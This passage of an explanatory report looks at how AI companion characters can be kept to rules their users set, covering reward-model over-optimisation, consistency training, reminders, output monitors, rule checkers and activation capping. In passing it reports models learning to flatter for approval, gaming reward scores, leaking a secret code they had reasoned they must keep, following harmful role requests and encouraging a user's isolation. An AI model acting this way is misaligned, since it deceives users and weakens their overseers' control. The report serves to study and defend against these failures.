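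For each version, the team collected conversations from staff, contractors and users, and removed private and unsafe material. It limited any one character to 3% of the sample so that a few popular characters would not dominate. Trained annotators read the character's description, the conversation and two possible replies, then chose the more engaging reply.

Other annotators tested how well characters kept to their descriptions. They chatted with a character and mildly challenged it to break its traits or instructions. At each turn they saw two replies and tagged any that violated the description. If both did, they wrote a reply that followed it.

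The team used the annotators' choices to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score r. The probability that annotators prefer reply A to reply B is modelled as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The scores depend on the system prompt, the character's instructions and the conversation, so this reward model, unlike Chai's, could in principle give a confession a low score because Mara's description rules it out. In annotators' live chats, the best version agreed with their choice only 65% of the time.

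The team then had the chat model and related models write several replies to each of many user messages, and trained the chat model on the highest-scoring replies. In a final stage of *reinforcement learning*, the chat model wrote new replies, and training made the high-scoring ones more likely.

Users' own reactions played a smaller part. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but used the predictions only to help choose training examples, because they considered them too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. For example, people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when flattery is common, so a model rewarded for predicted thumbs-ups could learn to flatter.

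### How much engagement rose

Meta tested a version by randomly assigning some users to it and others to the current model, then comparing the two groups for seven days. *Breadth* was the average share of days on which a person used the characters, so someone who chatted on three days out of seven contributed 3/7. *Depth* was the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who used them at all. The table shows the results after the launch. The last two columns show how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old one's, in chats by users and in chats by staff and contractors.

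| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model preferred it, user chats | Reward model preferred it, internal chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52% | 50% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 54% | 59% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 64% | 66% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 67% | 64% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 71% | 44% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 59% | 57% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68% | 57% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 56% | 50% |

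Seven of the eight versions raised breadth, and a different set of seven raised depth. On each measure, five of the gains were too large to attribute to chance.

Some of these gains came from pictures rather than better conversation. Version 9 let characters create pictures on request, and a separate test found that this feature alone raised breadth by 1.7%, as much as the whole version did. In version 10, characters began sending pictures unprompted, which Nie and colleagues call the main source of that version's gain.

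### Whether the characters still followed their instructions

The model's score on IFEval, a general test of whether models follow instructions that a program can check, rose from 59.2% in version 2 to 84.8% in version 7. The Llama model that Meta started from scored 87.5%, so the rise mostly restored an ability that the starting model already had. Scores on a broad test of knowledge also rose from 72% to 80% between those versions, which suggests that the models were improving in general.

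The rate at which characters violated their own instructions is more relevant to Mara. Staff and experts held mildly adversarial conversations with the characters, and a language model judged the replies:

| Version | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that violated instructions | 26.6% | 22.6% | 17.9% | 22.2% | 13.7% | 7.5% | 5.8% |

A violation could be the wrong tone, a lost personality trait or a refusal to discuss something harmless, so some of the improvement may come from characters refusing less, which is almost the opposite of observing a limit. Violations fell less on a broader set of conversations, from about 27% to about 16% over the whole project.

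Violations fell as Meta's characters became more engaging, so training for engagement does not have to weaken rule-following, at least for character instructions in general.

The evidence supports little beyond this, partly because of the timing. The violation rate had already fallen to 5.8% by version 8, before the large engagement gains in versions 11, 13 and 14. Nie and colleagues list no exact violation rates for those later versions, and only the broader measure covers the whole period.

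Meta was also training against violations throughout, using replies that annotators had tagged and rewritten. Engagement training might have made the model slightly worse at following rules while this other training improved it by more. To separate the two effects, Meta would have to train two models on the same engagement data, one with the tags and rewrites and one without.

Nie and colleagues tracked the share of replies with a positive tone, which rose from 47% in version 2 to 63% in version 8. They did not measure drama, but this rise suggests that the characters became more cheerful rather than more quarrelsome, though a cheerful Mara could still flirt with Daniel.

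### What went wrong with version 12

Version 12 scored higher with the reward model in users' chats than any earlier version, but people used it less. A reward model only estimates what people like, and it is least reliable for replies unlike those it learned from. If training pushes too hard for a high score, the model learns to write replies that score well but that users don't like. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

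In internal chats, the reward model preferred version 12 only 44% of the time. Nie and colleagues treat the gap between this figure and the one for user chats as a warning sign, and they now aim to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%. But version 14 reached 68% and had the largest gain in breadth, so that limit is rough at best. The gap between user chats and internal chats may be a better guide. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version, although a single failure is weak evidence.

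The same thing could happen with plots. Suppose users enjoy an occasional secret, and the reward model learns to score secrets highly. Heavy training could then give Mara a secret every evening, far more often than Sam enjoys.

A smaller experiment suggests that a habit can grow during training even when it isn't rewarded. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before scoring them, so the model gained nothing by using them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute this to the model copying and amplifying emojis in the training conversations. Meta's solution was to clean up the conversations as well as the scores. Chats full of jealousy might similarly make a companion act more jealous, even if the company never rewarded jealousy.

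### Rules about what happens in the story

Meta's reinforcement learning had the model continue an existing conversation with one reply, then scored that reply. An affair usually develops over several replies. Mara mentions Daniel's laugh, then hides her phone, and confesses a week later. The first two replies break no rule, so scoring replies one at a time is unlikely to discourage them, and by the time Mara confesses, the earlier replies already suggest an affair.

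Nie and colleagues do not report separate results for rules about events. The 5.8% violation rate could combine a much higher rate for rules like "has no other partner" with a lower one for rules like "speaks formally". Meta could test this by giving every version the same characters with rules about fidelity, holding long conversations that include jealous questions, and counting the violations. If the later, more engaging versions broke these rules more often, that would be the first direct evidence for the worry about drama.

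### Training on whole conversations

Other researchers have trained models directly for consistency. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is about models that play people, so that developers can practise on them before building AI tutors or therapists. These models are often too agreeable. For example, a simulated patient with depression may become cheerful after a few kind words.

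The researchers had two models talk to each other and asked a third, the judge, whether each line by the simulated person fitted the persona. They calculated

consistency = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_T) / T

where J is 1 if a line fits and 0 if it does not, and T is the number of lines. The training rewarded each fitting line, using whole conversations that the model had helped to write. The model therefore practised staying in character after its own earlier lines, including its mistakes, which Meta's method of training single replies did only indirectly.

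Training raised the consistency of Llama-3.1-8B by 58.5% in open conversation, 37.6% in patient roles and 20.6% in student roles. It improved consistency more than imitating example dialogues did, and consistency stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns.

The same judge supplied the training rewards and scored the results, so the model may have been over-optimised for that judge's scores. The judge agreed with human raters 75 to 90% of the time on this measure, and people who read ten of the trained model's conversations also saw an improvement. But an average over lines can hide a serious breach. If Mara is faithful in 59 lines and confesses to an affair in the sixtieth, she still scores 98%.

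Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats a persona as fixed and may penalize reasonable change. Sam might want Mara never to cheat but to become less shy as she gets to know him. A judge that compares every line with the original description could discourage her from becoming less shy as well as from cheating.

### Learning from good performances

For *PersonaArena*, Shi, Lian and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 personas from blog posts by ordinary people. They avoided fictional characters because these are often exaggerated and because models may have memorised the famous ones. Models played the personas in simulated social scenes, and three judge models rated the performances on eight qualities, including accurate behaviour, coherence and richness of interaction.

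The researchers divided the 50 best performances into 1,228 examples and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate them, which raised its average rating by 22%. Further training on 665 pairs of better and worse replies to the same situation brought the total gain to 28% and put the small model ahead of GPT-4.1.

The judges' overall ratings correlated at 0.68 with those of human raters, so they are a reasonable but imperfect guide. The combined score could also hide a trade-off that matters for Mara. Imitation most improved richness, the breadth and depth of a character's social responses. A confession about Daniel might score high on richness but low on accurate behaviour. Both scores rose by about 30% in this experiment, so making scenes richer did not generally make them less accurate, but Shi and colleagues did not test rules that forbid an event.

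Training on the wrong material can make a model worse at playing a character. In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, Krabbe and Shi (2026) fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, on text labelled with personality types. Most of the text came from online forum posts, and about 13% came from everyday dialogues that a program had labelled. The models then played people with given personalities in 225 conversations each, and three judge models tried to guess the personalities.

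The judges correctly identified whether a character was introverted or extraverted in 60% of cases with the original Ministral and in 45 to 46% with the two tuned versions, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. The judges did better with the original model in all 16 comparisons, and 15 of the differences were statistically significant. However, the judges often disagreed with one another, so it is uncertain how well they measured personality.

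Krabbe and Shi suspect that forum posts are poor training for dialogue. In one conversation, a speaker criticised someone harshly and then signed off with "Love you lots!", which would suit a social media post better than a work meeting. If a company fine-tunes Mara on romance chats to make her more affectionate, she could likewise pick up other habits from those chats.

### When the role conflicts with the model's morals

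Role-play training can also change how a model chooses between a character's values and conventional ones. Lai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *RoleCDE*, gave 17 models nearly 24,000 dilemmas in which the two conflict. In one, a community leader whose stated value is personal gain must decide whether to give in to a powerful resident at the expense of everyone else. The researchers calculated the share of decisions that favoured the role:

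role share = role decisions / (role decisions + conventional decisions)

Twelve of the models sided with the role in less than half of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 13% and GPT-4.1, the highest scorer, in 59%. Making the dilemmas harder changed little. These results fit the ANIMASK replays, in which characters often acted more mildly than their personas called for.

Lai and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models on examples of characters acting on their stated values. Both models followed the role more often in all eight categories of character, from finance to family. Asking the models to reason step by step instead of fine-tuning them had a weaker and less reliable effect. Fine-tuning lowered scores on standard tests of general ability by about three percentage points at most.

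The dilemmas have only two options and end after one decision, so they do not show what happens in a long relationship. Some characters are also odd, because a language model gave them values meant to oppose conventional morals. If a model's response expresses doubt that a community leader would put personal gain first, that may be a sensible interpretation of the role.

Fidelity is a conventional value, so a model's conventional habits normally support Mara's rule. Training that loosens those habits would help a user who wants a convincing villain, but it could remove a safeguard for Sam. The formula from ANIMASK, which multiplies the persona's call by the model's willingness, shows how. Suppose the training starts from the cautious model in the earlier example, with a willingness of 0.9 for staying faithful and 0.1 for straying, and makes the two equal. Suppose it also makes the model more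 responsive to the persona text, so that the rule's call for staying rises from 0.9 to 0.99:

| Model | Mara stays faithful with the rule | Mara stays faithful without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before role-play training | 99% | 90% |
| After role-play training | 99% | 50% |

Sam would notice no difference between the two models while the rule was in the input. If the app then cut the rule to make room for newer messages, the cautious model would still usually keep Mara faithful, but the model trained for role-play and engagement would write the affair about half the time.

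## Reminders, checks and steering during the conversation

Sam cannot retrain the model behind Mara to be more consistent, and the company may not want to. But a user or developer can still influence a trained model during a conversation by adding text to its input, checking what it writes, or adjusting its internal activity.

### Repeating the rule

The simplest measure is to repeat the rule near the latest message. Unlike split-softmax, this requires no access to the model's internal workings.

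Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD telling a friend about their school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every fourth message, four judge models rated the student's symptoms from 0 to 54 without seeing the persona.

In some conversations, a program reinserted the full persona text after messages 8, 16 and 24. In others, it inserted two sentences telling the model to remember its persona. Each insertion affected only the next reply and then disappeared from the history.

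| What the program inserted | Average score after 4 messages | Average score after 28 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| Two-sentence reminder | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| Complete persona text | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| Instruction written for the situation | 26.6 | 18.9 |

A separate monitor model wrote the instructions in the last row, but only when the total score had moved by more than about four points. It received the persona, the last four messages and a list of symptoms that had weakened or strengthened, then wrote a few sentences on what the student should change. After the eighth message, symptoms faded 87% more slowly with these instructions than with no reminder. The complete persona text slowed the decline by 35 to 38% and the short reminder by 22 to 27%.

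The 87% may be too optimistic because the monitor worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges rated. It may have raised the score more than it improved the character. Leins and colleagues also did not test whether the corrected conversations sounded natural or measure what the extra processing cost.

The effect of a reminder wore off quickly. Scores hardly changed from one rating to the next when there was a reminder in between, but fell by about five points when there was none. (The second figure includes the start of the conversation, when scores may have fallen faster anyway.) For Mara, this suggests repeating the rule with every message, which adds few tokens if the rule is one sentence. However, five reminders worked only slightly better than three.

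Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested reminders on models that played customers shopping or booking flights. At turns 4 and 7, they restated the customer's goal. They measured drift as D, the difference between the model's word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, and fitted a line to its change from one turn to the next:

change in D = a + b × D

If b is negative, drift tends to shrink when it is large and settles at D = −a/b, where the change is zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, reminders lowered this level from 20.4 to 17.6. They reduced measured drift by up to 30%, though it sometimes rose again later. These results support the idea that drift can level off, but the conversations were much shorter than Sam's, and a response that differs from GPT-4.1's does not necessarily break a rule.

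Some of a reminder's benefit may not come from its content. After a long coding session, Ding and colleagues inserted one short exchange that reminded the model it was an AI assistant and showed an example of the required format. In a test with four other formats, compliance rose by 8.1 percentage points, but an exchange with the same structure and no identity reminder worked just as well. A fair test of a fidelity reminder for Mara would compare it with an equally long reminder about something unrelated, such as her favourite tea.

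### Finding the right memory

A rule in the prompt can still seem irrelevant to a scene, such as one where Mara hands a rain-soaked Daniel a towel.

Wang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Role-Playing*, reorganised persona text to help a model see which part of it applies. Their version lists the character's main traits, followed by typical situations. Each situation has cue phrases, the character's feelings and usual behaviour, and the part of the story in which it applies. Sam might write:

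> Situation: another man pays attention to Mara. Cues: Daniel, a late message, a compliment, being alone together. Behaviour: Mara is friendly, mentions Sam and keeps her distance.

The prompt then tells the model to start from the main traits, choose the situation that fits the conversation, stay within what the character could know, and write the reply. The whole persona stays in the prompt, so the app does not have to search a database.

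Wang and colleagues tested this on scenes from ten English and six Chinese novels. A judge model rated eight qualities of each reply from 1 to 10, and the researchers adjusted the ratings to match those of one human rater.

| Model | Ordinary persona summary | Structured persona and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.11 | 7.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.95 | 8.12 |
| GLM-4.7 | 8.11 | 8.13 |
| Qwen3-Max | 8.08 | 8.07 |

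The smallest model in the table gained the most, and the two large ones hardly changed. An ordinary character card with headings scored 7.91 on Qwen3-8B, so headings alone did not help.

The ratings for choosing the relevant part of the persona, which matter most for Mara, barely changed on Qwen3-8B (8.42 to 8.44) and fell on Qwen3-Max (8.41 to 8.22). Most of Qwen3-8B's gain came from keeping to the persona in general and sounding more natural. The method lengthens the prompt only slightly, but someone has to write the situations. It is also untested in long conversations, because each test ended after one reply.

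Apps that store more memories than fit in the prompt have to search them. *We Are What We Remember* (2026) describes a system that keeps notes on the character, the user and their relationship, each linked to the original dialogue. It updates the notes after ten new memories accumulate. For each new message, a model infers what the user needs and uses the notes to find relevant passages.

The system does not save these inferences as memories. If it guesses that Sam wants a jealous scene tonight, it will not treat that guess as a fact about him next week.

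### Warning the model about a conflict

Models can often recognise a broken rule when asked about it directly. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) told Gemma-4-31B in the system message to respond only in English. The user later asked for the previous reply in French. The model kept to English in 61.7% of cases after one unrelated exchange and in none after eight. But the model almost always answered correctly when the researchers asked whether the request conflicted with an earlier instruction, or whether the reply had broken one.

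Kariyappa and Suh used this ability in two monitors, both running on the same model as the chat. The *input monitor* checks the conversation while the model writes its reply. If the latest message conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction, according to the monitor, the program discards the reply, adds a warning about the conflict and has the model start again. The *output monitor* checks the finished draft against the higher-ranked instructions and has the model revise it if necessary.

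The tests of the monitors covered 541 conflicts over rules such as word counts and required or forbidden words, with up to eight exchanges between the rule and the conflicting request. The output monitor reduced violations by 81 to 99% across Gemma-4-31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The input monitor helped less. Even without a monitor, a fixed warning to follow the higher-ranked instruction reduced violations sharply.

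Results were less consistent on safety rules, and the fixed warning sometimes made Claude worse at following them. When an attacker kept adapting its requests, the input monitor cut successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by 45% and the output monitor cut them by 30%.

The monitors also slow down responses. In a test with Gemma, the input monitor increased the median response time by 17% and the output monitor by 48%, even when nothing needed correcting.

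For Mara, the output monitor is more promising than the input monitor. An input monitor should find nothing to flag in Sam's question about who is texting her. If Sam asked for a confession, it would issue a warning, even though he might want the scene. The output monitor checks Mara's reply before Sam sees it, so it can catch a confession that nobody requested.

It can also catch a model that identifies a rule and then breaks it. In one test, a user asked a model for its instructions as pseudocode. The model wrote in its reasoning that it must not reveal a secret code, then included the code in its answer.

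Both monitors check only for conflicts with instructions that outrank the user's. For either monitor to check Sam's rule, a developer would have to put it in the system message or add it to the monitor's instructions.

### Checking every draft against the rules

A separate model can also check the drafts. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge conversations against any written list of rules, which might include a company's ban on offering refunds. They created 40,000 such lists for training and 543 conversations for testing. People designed the test conversations and wrote them with a language model's help.

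Many earlier checkers used fixed categories such as violence. LlamaGuard3, which is supposed to accept custom rules, scored only 13.1% on the test, on a measure that penalises both missed violations and false alarms. The eight-billion-weight DynaGuard model did better than GPT-4o mini. It can also generate an explanation of what is wrong, which the chat model can use to correct its draft.

Hoover and colleagues report that general-purpose models judge most accurately when they check one rule at a time. A companion app could therefore ask only whether a draft contradicts "Mara has no other partner", and leave out the rules about her childhood and taste in music. Checking ten rules this way would take ten judgments per draft. The rules in DynaGuard were written mainly for business assistants, and a breach in a story can be harder to recognise. If Mara says "I stayed at Daniel's again", she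 might be having an affair, or she might have needed somewhere to sleep because her boiler was broken.

Even a rare failure matters when a user receives hundreds of replies. As an invented example, suppose 0.5% of Mara's replies break the rule. If each reply is independent of the others, the chance of at least one breach in 200 replies is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Now suppose a checker catches nine breaches in ten and the model always corrects them. Only 0.05% of the replies that reach Sam break the rule, and the chance falls to

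1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

The risk grows over time. If Sam gets 40 replies an evening, he has a 50% chance of seeing a breach within four evenings without the checker and within about five weeks with it.

Real replies are not independent, because one flirtation makes another more likely. If breaches cluster, Sam is less likely to see any at all than if the same average number were spread out independently, but may see several in one evening. The checker's mistakes may also cluster. If it misses one hint about Daniel, it will probably miss similar ones.

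### What false alarms do to a tense scene

A checker can also object to replies that break no rule. Suppose Daniel tells Mara that he loves her, and in the model's draft she looks at the floor and cannot answer. Sam may have spent a week building up to this moment. If the checker treats her silence as infidelity, the model might rewrite the reply so that she tells Daniel she loves Sam and shows him out. The rewrite ends the scene needlessly, and the calmer reply then influences what follows.

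In the same invented example, 200 drafts contain one breach on average, and the checker catches it 90% of the time. The number of unnecessary rewrites depends on how often it objects to harmless drafts:

| Harmless drafts it objects to | Unnecessary rewrites in 200 drafts | Share of all objections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.4 | 31% |
| 2% | 4 | 82% |
| 12% | 24 | 96% |

Breaches are rare, so most objections are mistaken even at a false-alarm rate of 2%. The rate might be higher for Sam, because harmless drafts look most like breaches in the tense scenes he enjoys.

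Kariyappa and Suh measured needless warnings on requests compatible with the rules. The rates ranged from 0 to 20.8%, and every rate above 3% came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the output monitor, these are rates of mistaken judgments about the user's request, so they do not show how often it would rewrite a harmless draft. Gemma completed almost as many of the compatible tasks with either monitor as without one, but those tasks had answers a program could check, and such a check can miss a loss of tension in a scene.

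*Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026) describes a system that tries to limit the damage from corrections by changing a draft only if it finds at least two violations, so a single false alarm has no effect. This could fail for Mara, because an affair might break only one of Sam's rules. The system also tells the model to make only small, local edits, which seems better suited to fiction. The model could remove a sentence of confession and keep the rain, the towel and the awkward silence.

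### Whether strict checking makes characters dull

A user might object that a character who always passes these checks is boring. If a checker compares every draft with a description of Mara as shy and cheerful, she may never become confident or lose her temper. Two papers describe related problems. *Staying In Character* (2026) uses the term *stylistic monotony* for what happens when a profile reduces a character to one way of expressing themselves. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) warns that old memories can make a character more consistent but less able to change.

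But Sam does not have to enforce the whole description. He can forbid one plot and leave the rest open:

> Forbidden: Mara has a romantic or sexual relationship with anyone except Sam. Allowed: jealousy, arguments, secrets, and other people falling in love with Mara.

A checker given only this rule has no basis for flagging Mara when she shouts at Sam or hides a letter from her sister. The list of permitted events may also reduce false alarms, since it marks Daniel's declaration of love as acceptable.

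This answers much, but not all, of the objection. Some stories are exciting because the reader does not know whether the character will stay faithful. If Sam knows that a program will remove any affair, Daniel may no longer seem like a threat. Sam would have to choose between suspense and the guarantee, and the app could let him switch the checker off for a scene. No known study has measured whether users find companions duller when a program enforces a single rule about the plot.

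### Holding the model near a chosen character

A developer can also try to prevent a breach before the model writes it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far a model had moved from its usual assistant manner and limited that distance.

The researchers had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and again as the ordinary assistant. A model's internal activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers separately for the role answers and the assistant answers. The difference between the two averages is a direction they call the assistant axis.

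Conversations about coding and writing stayed near the assistant end of this axis, while conversations about users' emotional problems and philosophical conversations about AI moved away from it. Companion apps involve a lot of emotional conversation, so their models may often be far from the assistant end.

To hold a model in place, Lu and colleagues used *activation capping*, which sets a minimum position on the axis:

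h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the internal activity, v is the axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the model's current position along that axis, and τ is the minimum position. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2 units in the direction of the assistant. If the position is 7, the formula changes nothing.

Lu and colleagues applied this capping to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested it on 1,100 prompts that gave the model a role likely to comply with a harmful request. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

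Capping might make Mara less dramatic, because "dramatic" is one of the traits far from the assistant end, but much of what makes her a companion probably lies there too. In Gemma 2 27B, "romantic" was one of the roles least like an assistant. With capping, Qwen still played an information broker involved in insider trading, but it refused the user's illegal requests or suggested ethical alternatives. Mara might likewise keep her name but sound more like an adviser than a girlfriend.

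The axis also does not measure fidelity. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, although the demon gave harmful answers more often. A devoted Mara and an unfaithful Mara could also be equally far from it, in which case capping would push both towards the assistant without favouring the devoted one. Capping might still reduce affairs, since assistants tend to write cautious stories, but it would do so by making Mara less like the character Sam wrote.

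A developer could instead look for a direction that separates faithful replies from unfaithful ones in the same scenes, and set a minimum along it. This is plausible because earlier researchers found directions for individual traits, but no known study has tried it on fidelity. The direction would have to distinguish Mara having an affair from Mara comforting a friend whose husband had one.

Capping towards the assistant may be more useful for a different problem in companion apps, where replies can reinforce a user's isolation. In one test conversation, a simulated user who was withdrawing from other people told Qwen they would never talk to anyone else. Without capping, Qwen replied, "I will be with you forever". With capping, it still offered support but encouraged contact with others.

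### What Sam can do without the developer

Sam's options depend on whether he uses a hosted app or runs a program such as SillyTavern himself:

| Measure | Hosted app | SillyTavern |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the rule | Sam can type it into his messages | Sam can have the program add it after every message |
| Describing situations and cues | Sam can do this if the form has enough space | Sam can do this |
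| Searching memories by meaning | Needs the developer | Sam can switch on a basic version |
| Monitors and draft checkers | Need the developer | Need additional software |
| Limiting internal activity | Needs the developer | Needs an open model and programming skills |

If Sam typed the reminder into the chat, it would stay in the history. The tests did not cover this, because Leins and colleagues removed each reminder after one reply. "You have no other partner, Mara" also sounds like something a suspicious boyfriend would say, and could make the chat look more like a story about betrayal. Sam could put the reminder in brackets, mark it as a note about the story, and use the positive wording from his rewritten rule. If the app allows it, he could delete the note after Mara replies.

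He can also check the replies himself and regenerate a confession before answering. Unlike an automatic checker, though, he has to read it first.
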